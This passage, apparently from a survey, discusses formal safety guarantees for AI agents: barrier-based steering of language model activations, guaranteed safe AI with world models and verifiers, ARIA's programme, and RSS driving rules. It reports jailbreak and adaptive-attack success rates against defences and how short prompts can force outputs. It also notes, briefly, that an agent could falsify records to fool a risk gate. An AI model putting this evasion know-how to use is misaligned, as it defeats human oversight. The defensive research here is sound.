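This may be partly because the classifier was trained on complete texts but has to classify fragments. For example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" starts negatively but ends positively. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a filter that generates three tokens before each check. With two candidates per step, all of its texts counted as positive, compared with 70% under a method that simply picks the better candidate.

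Neither paper proves that a permitted token always exists. In Kim's terms, $h$ is a candidate barrier that nobody has shown to be valid. For $\rho = 1$, the filter discarded about 350 tokens for each one it used, so in a harder task it might find no permitted token.

### Reachability inside the model

A filter on the next token can detect a problem too late, as Llama Guard did in the driving test. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to predict where a text is heading. Their state is the model's *activation* at layer 20, the list of numbers that layer computes for the latest token.

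The margin is $m = 0.5 - c$, where $c$ is the probability, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, that the text so far is offensive. A network then learns the value

$$V(z_t) = \min_{k \ge t} m(z_k)$$

where $z_t$ is the activation at step $t$. Unlike the safety value function for the car, this formula has no maximum over actions. It predicts whether the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes, so a negative value does not mean that failure is unavoidable. The formula also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. Most chatbots choose at random among several likely ones, which makes the future less predictable.

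On Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the texts that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the others. Across five models, it raised the alarm an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive content. But most texts are harmless, so a 25% false alarm rate matters. On one test dataset, 14% of Llama 2 7B's answers were offensive. At those rates, about six in ten alarms would be false.

When the value falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest value. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had produced offensive text without steering. Between 54% and 85% of the new texts were inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier steering methods.

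The same classifier defined the failure set and scored the results, so these figures do not show how another judge would rate the texts. Steering also made the answers less related to their prompts, so an answer could be inoffensive but useless to the user. One example began as a question about how the reader would feel in a victim's place, and steering replaced the victim with "a 5000mm snowstorm".

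### Learned constraint sets

Chen and colleagues learn the safe region directly from examples that people or classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. Their method, SaP, draws flat boundaries through the space of activations. The safe region is the part on the safe side of every boundary, a shape called a *polytope*. When an activation falls outside this region, SaP searches for a nearby one inside it, and the model continues from there.

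The polytope comes from a theorem about constrained Markov decision processes. If several policies are safe, then so is any policy whose average features are a weighted average of theirs. These features are averaged over everything a policy does, but SaP applies its boundaries to the activation for a single text, so the theorem motivates the shape but does not prove that the texts inside it are safe. On held-out examples from three models, the polytope classified 84% to 91% correctly. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified 88% to 97% correctly, which suggests flat boundaries do not fit the data especially well.

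Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use curved boundaries. They train neural networks $b_1, \dots, b_K$ to be non-negative on safe activations, with at least one of them negative on each unsafe activation. They then combine the networks into one barrier function:

$$B(z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\,b_k(z)}$$

This $B$ is never greater than the smallest $b_k$, so keeping $B$ non-negative satisfies every limit. However, the system can intervene even when no limit is broken. For example, with $\kappa = 100$ and 14 barriers all equal to 0.02, $B$ is about −0.006, which triggers an intervention.

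For each new token, BarrierSteer checks whether the activation meets the barrier condition and, if not, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. A formula gives the correction directly, which took 2.4 milliseconds per token on the smallest model tested, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP's search.

Tran and colleagues tested the method against attempts to make models produce harmful text. Nine of the attack methods had also supplied the training data, though the harmful requests in the test were new. A tenth, the *adaptive* attack, optimises its prompts against the defended model and played no part in training. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

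| Model | Familiar attacks: no defence | Familiar attacks: SaP | Familiar attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Adaptive attack: SaP | Adaptive attack: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

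BarrierSteer stopped nearly all familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma 2, with large differences between training runs. The right-hand columns are the better guide to security, because an attacker who can study a defence will not use only familiar attacks. On Llama 2, adding safety reminders around the user's prompt also cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%. But with the reminders, the model refused 68% of harmless requests, up from 42%, while BarrierSteer left the refusal rate almost unchanged.

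Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising the steering strength a hundredfold cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even at the normal strength, steering reduced Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems from 25% to 13%, while the other three models lost less than two percentage points.

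The theorem behind BarrierSteer guarantees that the correction keeps the activation in the learned region if a simple local approximation of the model's behaviour holds. An attack can succeed by exploiting errors in the approximation or by producing harmful text whose activations the barrier classifies as safe. Tran and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to activations and make it conditional on the barriers being correct.

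Unlike a moving car, a system that generates text can go back, by deleting words that nobody has read yet. The *RBCBF* method treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up earlier in the text, and rewrites from an earlier point. An agent cannot go back in this way once it has sent a payment.

### Which outputs an input can bring about

Control engineers call a system *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it to any state. For a language model, the input is text. Given existing text $x$, let $R_k(x)$ be the set of outputs that somebody can make the most likely continuation by adding at most $k$ tokens. Promising that a harmful output will never be the most likely continuation means promising that it lies outside $R_k(x)$ for every $x$.

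Bhargava and colleagues measured such sets in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They took passages from Wikipedia and looked for short prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. Adding at most ten tokens was enough for the passage's true next token in over 97% of cases, and for the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely at least 85% of the time. Some short prompts even made the least likely token the most likely.

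These results show that a low probability under ordinary prompts is poor evidence that an output is out of reach. They concern only single tokens and old models, so they do not show that a ten-token prompt can produce any paragraph an attacker wants. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto et al., 2023) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though possibly with a small probability.

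Failing to find a prompt that produces a given output is weak evidence that none exists, because there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens. Guaranteeing that none exists requires an upper bound on what any prompt can do. Bhargava and colleagues prove such a bound for a single self-attention layer, the component that combines information from different tokens. Their proof does not cover a full model, which stacks dozens of these layers with other components in between.

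Controllability can also help the defender. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a method that adds one adjustable token in front of every prompt to steer the output. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a simplified model, controlling this first token is enough to turn any function that meets mild conditions into a valid barrier. The result holds for almost every choice of model weights.

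*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this type of model. It treats the passage through the network's layers as continuous time, during which the tokens' activations move along smooth paths. Correcting the first token affects the last token's toxicity score only indirectly, much as braking changes a car's speed at once but its position only later. The filter therefore has to act on the score's trend before the score gets close to the limit.

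An ordinary barrier would let the score come arbitrarily close to the limit. Singh and colleagues replace it with a function that grows without bound as the distance $h$ to the limit shrinks towards a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, such as

$$W(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}$$

If the control keeps $W$ finite, $h$ stays above $\varepsilon$. $h$ provably never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target, as long as the system starts in suitable conditions and stays in a region where the first token has enough influence.

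A proof that holds for almost every choice of weights does not show whether a particular model has such a region. The exceptional weights can differ between texts, so someone has to check the deployed weights on every relevant text. The proof also allows corrections of any size and leaves out separate layers, rounding and random sampling. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this idealised model and the classifier's score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model. Their simulations use a small transformer.

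A developer's safety prompt and an attacker's text enter the same model, so it matters which is chosen first. A fixed safety prompt has to work against every later message. A filter that recomputes its correction for each token has an easier task, because it only has to respond to the message already received. An attacker can still get past the filter by aiming for a bad output that it misclassifies.

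If the forbidden output is a specific string, such as a customer's account number, a program can compare the text with the string and block any token that would complete it. This guarantees that the string never appears, whatever the prompt, but it does not cover the same number written in words or spread over two messages. Blocking every way of expressing the same information again requires a classifier.

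### Boundaries drawn from labelled examples

Each steering method above relies on a classifier or a learned region to decide what is safe. A proof that the system stays inside the region therefore shows that it is safe only as far as the labels are correct and the classifier learned from them correctly.

The labels are often crude. Tran and colleagues give the activation at every token the label of the whole answer. If an answer ends with instructions for making a weapon, its polite opening words are also labeled unsafe. This may help the barrier react early, but it also trains the barrier to associate ordinary openings with danger.

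A safety margin can absorb small errors. Singh and colleagues need a smooth function, so they replace a classifier that is not smooth with a smooth approximation. If the scores from the classifier and its approximation never differ by more than $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ in the approximation leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ in the original. For example, with a margin of 0.10 and a maximum error of 0.03, at least 0.07 remains.

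The same reasoning would cover the gap between the classifier and real harm if that gap could be bounded for every text. Nobody has such a bound, and an average accuracy of 91% does not provide one. If the classifier scores even one harmful text as very safe, any margin smaller than that error fails, and attackers search for such texts.

More and better labels can reduce these errors, but they cannot supply facts that are missing from the text, such as whether the goods on an invoice ever arrived. ReGuard, the filter by Pandya and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because it learned from simulated outcomes instead of labelled texts.

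For the payment agent, constrained training and steering could make fraudulent payments and abusive emails less common. They would be a poor way to enforce the monthly cap, because the rule $p + r \le 500$ needs no labels. A filter over text, such as CBF-LLM, can keep its classifier when the developer installs a new language model. With a barrier over activations, however, the developer has to collect new activations and train the barrier again, because the numbers in the new model's layer 20 have different meanings.

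## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

To limit the effects of an agent's actions, a designer needs a description of how the environment responds to those actions. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing AI safety proofs on such descriptions. The paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone cannot supply them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

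### A model, a specification and a verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the agent. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the agent meets the specification in the world model. In simplified form, the guarantee is

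$$\max_{m \in M}\ P_m^{\pi}(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $M$ is a set of world models and $\delta$ is the risk budget. Each model can assign probabilities to chance events. The set $M$ covers things that nobody can put a probability on, and the proof has to hold for every model in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

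For example, suppose the payment agent may lose at most €200 in total to suppliers who take money in advance and never deliver. Let $u$ be the total it has paid for goods that have not arrived. The world model allows every supplier to deliver on time, deliver late or disappear. The agent pays $x$ in advance only if $u + x \le 200$. The loss can never exceed $u$, so the limit holds whatever the suppliers do. But a single slow delivery can stop the agent from ordering anything else. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which goods have arrived, so a forged delivery note can lead to losses above €200.

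Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
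| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic with learned definitions of some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
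| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

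"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats a verifier at level 8 or above as necessary for a strong guarantee. However, a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. A level 9 proof about a black-box simulator gives little assurance about the real system if the simulator is wrong.

Different limits for the same agent can need different world models. "The gate passes no payment instruction above €200" is a claim about the gate's output, so it can hold regardless of what happens outside the gate. The limit on advance payments needs a model of deliveries, and a limit on "harm to the user" would need a model of nearly everything the agent can affect.

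Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an agent can satisfy the specification completely. "Earn as much as possible" does not qualify, because the agent could always earn more and so would have a reason to exploit every flaw in the wording. A specification can also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car hits nobody" is a much clearer limit than "the car recognises pedestrians", which is hard to define formally.

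### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple turned this framework into a research programme at ARIA, the British research agency. Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis uses the term *gatekeeper* for an AI that works out the consequences of an agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Together with the deployment rules in the position paper, the workflow is:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people audit it.
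2. The people affected agree on a specification, including an acceptable risk.
3. Training produces a controller for the task and a more cautious backup controller.
4. AI models search for a proof that the main controller keeps the risk within the limit, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof.
5. If the search finds a case in which the controller fails, that case goes back into training.
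6. An approved controller runs for a limited period while a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If they disagree, the backup takes over.

As with barrier certificates, the AI that searches for the proof does not have to be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code written by people. They also expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than the agent's policy. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

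An example specification in the 2024 thesis limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. It does not cover people whom inaction would also have harmed. This matters for a power grid, where doing nothing can cause a blackout.

The limited period in step 6 limits how much errors in the world model can add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99.9% over 100 steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in 100,000, and confirming such a low error rate would take a very large amount of data.

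### A cautious choice among plausible theories

Several world models may fit the same data and disagree about the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, bound the risk without knowing which model is right. They call each candidate a *theory* $\tau$ and give it a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After observing data $D$, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability:

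$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

Theories that predicted the data $D$ well gain probability. Each theory $\tau$ also gives a probability, $P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$, that a proposed action $x$ causes harm.

Suppose the payment agent is about to pay a new supplier, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is honest | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
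| The supplier is careless | 8% | 5% | 0.0040 |
| The supplier is a fraud | 2% | 90% | 0.0180 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 2.3%, so a gate that uses the average with a limit of 5% would allow the payment. The cautious rule instead uses the risk under the theory with the largest product. That risk is 90%, so the gate blocks the payment.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the risk predicted by the cautious theory eventually stays at or above the true risk, provided that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. As data accumulate, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Any theory with a larger product of probability and predicted risk must then predict a higher risk than the true theory does. The theorem does not establish how many observations this takes.

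An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The gate then uses the highest risk under any remaining theory. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, this risk is at least as high as the true risk at every step.

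Like the probabilistic barriers, the proof uses Ville's inequality. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior is at most $\delta$. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list.

In the example, $\alpha = 5\%$ removes the fraud theory and gives a bound of 5%, while $\alpha = 1\%$ keeps it and gives a bound of 90%. If the fraud theory has a prior of 10% and the user wants 95% confidence in case it is true, $\alpha$ must be below 0.5%. A designer who wants protection against unlikely theories must make $\alpha$ very small, and the gate's bound then has to cover many far-fetched theories.

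Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten possible actions. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so 1,024 strings are possible. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. With $\alpha$ near zero, the gate blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as using the average risk. Each string had a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, which makes the gate very cautious.

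The theorems also need a true theory that is right about harm, and the data may not help identify it. Suppose one theory predicts when a payment is lost, and another predicts when the accounts *record* it as lost. As long as the records are correct, no observation can distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay on the list. If the agent then falsifies a record, the new data favour the wrong theory. The gate can block the first attempt if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

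Bengio and colleagues list several other obstacles. Exact posteriors usually require too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. There is also no bound on how many harmless actions the gate would block.

### ARIA's programme changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to demonstrate the gatekeeper in practice. The 2024 plan had three areas. The first would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. The second would fund a single British institution to adapt AI models for writing world models, finding proofs and training verifiable controllers. The third would apply the results to tasks such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains.

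Dalrymple also hoped the plan would lead governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his analysis, such an agreement required the approach to be ready in less than 15 years and to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection for the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the institution was meant to develop. He also thought ARIA would probably have chosen no team.

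Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for machine learning to the tools. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is starting with cybersecurity because AI is strengthening attackers and earlier projects had shown that verified software can withstand them. Another reason, Dalrymple said in the interview, is that ARIA needs results sooner and feedback comes faster in information technology.

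Neither reason for the change was a failed proof, so the change is not evidence that the gatekeeper cannot work. But the cancelled area was supposed to show that a learned controller for a complex system could have proven risk bounds and outperform existing controllers. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann plans to move on to power grids and other physical systems only as the tools mature.

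*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project from ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call. Keystone is building verified software for running language models, with partners at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Fast versions of this software take shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations when two prompts begin the same way. The proof has to show that the results still match a simple mathematical definition of what the model computes. This would ensure that the software runs the model correctly, but it would not prevent the model from making bad decisions, such as approving a fraudulent invoice.

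The guaranteed safe AI newsletter made a similar change, announcing a more explicit focus on AI security in its issue *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025).

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) observed that such proofs were still uncommon in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft, and predicted that AI would make them mainstream.

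AI has since removed much of this work. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a blog about a programming language for verified software, reports that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. The change came with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and especially with coding tools such as Claude Code that let models work as agents. Agents can also write proofs for other proof tools, such as Lean, Coq and Dafny.

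Each theorem covers only what it states, however many proofs AI writes. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not rule out wrong answers, or memory errors on larger inputs.

As AI takes over the proofs, people's mistakes are more likely to be in the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann wants tools that help people audit these. For example, an AI could prove that the payments a gate has recorded never total more than €500. A gate that fails to record some payments can satisfy this theorem even when the actual payments total more than €500.

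Verified software would also strengthen the filters and shields described earlier, which work only if the agent cannot bypass or alter them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, verification is likely to secure substantial parts of AI systems, but not to eliminate all risks.

### The gap between the model and the world

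*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof depends on its assumptions and on how well the formal model matches the deployed system. The match can be close for software, because a program is already a formal text with defined rules. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, is that a proof covers only a model of the world, and nobody can model biology or human behaviour well enough to guarantee safety there. Structural engineers also rely on models, for example to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, but Dickson thinks that guaranteed safe AI requires far more of its models.

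The strength of this objection depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to cover the machine, and Dickson's objection has little force, though the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. If the specification is "nothing that could harm human health", the proof needs a model of how any sequence might affect the body, and nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

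One reply is to use conservative models, such as the one that let suppliers do anything. This works when the agent can limit what is at stake, as with advance payments, but works badly when the harm depends on how somebody reacts. If the model allows the recipient of an email to do anything in response, no email can be proved harmless. Ruling out some reactions makes more emails acceptable, but again requires predicting what people will do.

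Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, replies that a proof does not have to simulate everything that might happen. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy $E = \tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2$ never changes, so its distance from the rest position never exceeds $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness $k$ of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres. The argument works like a barrier certificate and can handle very complicated motion. But it depends on a known law of motion, and no comparable law describes how suppliers behave.

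Designers can also build systems whose safety is easier to prove, as recommended in a reply to Dickson in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. For example, the user could give the payment agent a prepaid card with €500 on it, so that the cap no longer depends on the agent's own accounting. This is often the best answer where the designer controls the system, but it doesn't work for systems that can't be redesigned, such as the human body.

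Runtime checks can reveal that a model no longer fits, although the evidence may come too late. Suppose the world model puts the risk of fraud at 1% per payment, but the true rate has risen to 5%. If the model were still correct, a monitor that raises the alarm after two frauds in 20 payments would give a false alarm in about 1.7% of 20-payment periods. At the true rate, it would miss the change in 74% of them, and by the time it raised the alarm, the user would already have lost two payments. Monitoring works better when the model fails gradually and the backup controller can still prevent serious harm.

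Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing these assumptions down is useful because others can then challenge them. But explicit assumptions don't make a low calculated risk credible if nobody can say how wrong the model might be.

Their other argument is less convincing. They reason that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the agent might take. The AI's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

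The remaining option is to choose narrow domains. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understand, where the necessary measurements are possible and small measurement errors do not ruin the predictions. For the payment agent, the account balance, the backups and the money at risk with suppliers come close to meeting these conditions. Predicting whether a blunt email will lose the user an important customer does not meet them, and a better proof search would not help.

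## Writing down the limits for an autonomous agent

A perfect model of how customers react to emails would predict the consequences of each email, but somebody would still have to decide which consequences are acceptable and write that decision in a form a program can check. Engineers have done this in full for some everyday activities, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

### A safe following distance

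In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules precise enough for mathematical proofs. They developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a self-driving car never *cause* an accident. The more obvious limit, that the car never be in an accident, is too strict, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and a rule that kept it out of such situations would keep it off the road. The RSS requirement follows the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A reasonable driver makes some assumptions about what other drivers will do, and RSS turns these assumptions into numbers.

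Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than $b_f$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's.

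Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then $10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25$, or about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance falls to about 22 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may continue for the response time, accelerating at no more than $a$, and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The gap was safe just before the response began, so the response ends without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following RSS do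 not collide along the direction of the road.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 m/s² it would stop five metres sooner, and a rear car that had started at the minimum distance and used its full allowance would hit it at about 6 m/s. A higher $b_f$ is less likely to be exceeded but requires a longer gap. With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat it as a stationary obstacle and stay 65 metres behind.

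This choice also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 2,670 cars an hour when that distance is 22 metres, 1,590 when it is 40 metres and 1,020 when it is 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

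The rules must also be compatible. In this simple version of RSS, each car ahead sets an upper limit on the acceleration of the car behind, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If drivers also had to speed up whenever another car approached quickly from behind, a driver might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Barrier functions can conflict in the same way.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS uses equations to describe how cars move but does not state its rules in a formal logic, which makes their implications hard to work out. The paper adds a logic of obligation and permission, in which drivers are obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts.

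### Where the guarantee applies

The braking figures above assume a particular road surface. If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while a front car with better tyres can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises from 40 to 59 metres. RSS allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow.

Developers of self-driving cars also state the conditions under which a car may drive itself, called its *operational design domain*. An example is "motorways, in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 km/h". The safety argument then has to cover only those conditions. But the car must detect when it is about to leave them, and it needs a fallback policy, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, that still works outside them.

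The payment agent could have an operational design domain too, such as "invoices in euros, from existing suppliers, with bank data less than an hour old". A program can check each of these conditions before every payment. Other conditions are harder to check, such as whether a supplier has become dishonest, because the agent has no sensor for that as a car does for rain.

### "Do not disclose confidential information"

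Suppose the user now gives the payment agent this instruction, which most office workers would understand. Turning it into a formal limit takes the same steps as formalizing the safe distance.

First, somebody has to choose the variables. The safe distance depends on two speeds and a few parameters. Whether an email discloses something confidential depends on its contents, who will read it, what they already know and why they need the information. The user's accountant may see bank details that a supplier should not. Suppose two firms bid for a contract, and the agent tells one of them that the average bid was €9,000. Most people would learn little from that figure, but a firm that bid €10,000 can work out that its rival bid €8,000. The state would therefore have to include what each recipient knows, and the agent can observe only a small part of that.

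The rule in Ray's running example needs fewer variables because it only forbids sending personal data to anyone outside an approved list. It is easier to enforce but covers less. It would let the agent disclose the average bid, which is not personal data, and send any personal data to someone on the approved list.

The next step is to decide whether a particular email breaks the rule. A car can measure the gap to the next car, with a safety margin to absorb measurement error, but deciding whether information is confidential usually requires judgement. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "hard" evidence, which a program can check without relying on the agent, from "soft" evidence, which depends on the agent's word. Rerunning a test suite gives hard evidence that software passes it, whereas the agent's statement that it passes is soft evidence.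 For the payment agent, a program can confirm that an email contains none of the account numbers on a list, but the claim that the email contains nothing confidential is soft if only the agent makes it.

Their formal definition is looser than this. Evidence counts as hard if some deterministic program accepts or rejects it without access to the agent's internal state. The verdict need not be correct, so a text classifier with no randomness would qualify even if it were often wrong. Its consistency helps with audits, but it still makes the misses and false alarms that Ray measured.

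The third step is to set a threshold. Suppose a judge estimates the probability $p$ that an email would disclose something confidential, and its estimates are accurate on average. Holding the email for review costs $c$, and disclosure would cost $L$. If the user cares only about the expected cost, the gate should hold the email when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs €5, the threshold is 10% for a staff phone list whose disclosure would cost €50, and 0.005% for a merger plan whose disclosure would cost €100,000. A single threshold for all emails would be either too strict for the phone list or far too lax for the merger plan. The gate therefore also needs an estimate of what disclosing each email would cost, which requires another judgement. No test can measure the cost of revealing that a colleague is ill in the way a test track can measure how hard a car brakes.

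Finally, the instruction has to become a formula. Suppose the user allows disclosure with the client's permission. One translation is

$$\text{Send}_t(x,r) \wedge \text{Conf}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Permit}_{t'}(x,r) \text{ for some } t' < t$$

In words, if the agent sends confidential information $x$ to recipient $r$ at time $t$, the client must have permitted this at some earlier time $t'$. Under this formula, permission from January still counts after the client withdraws it in February. Adding "with no withdrawal between $t'$ and $t$" fixes that. The formula still leaves open whether permission to share a contract covers a summary of it, and whether the client's assistant can give permission. A human employee would ask when such a case came up, but whoever writes the formula must decide in advance or add a rule that sends unclear cases to the user.

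### Rule languages for agents

Several research groups have designed small languages so that users can write such rules without programming a whole gate. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, each rule consists of an event, the conditions to check and the response. For the payment agent, a rule about new payees would be:

```
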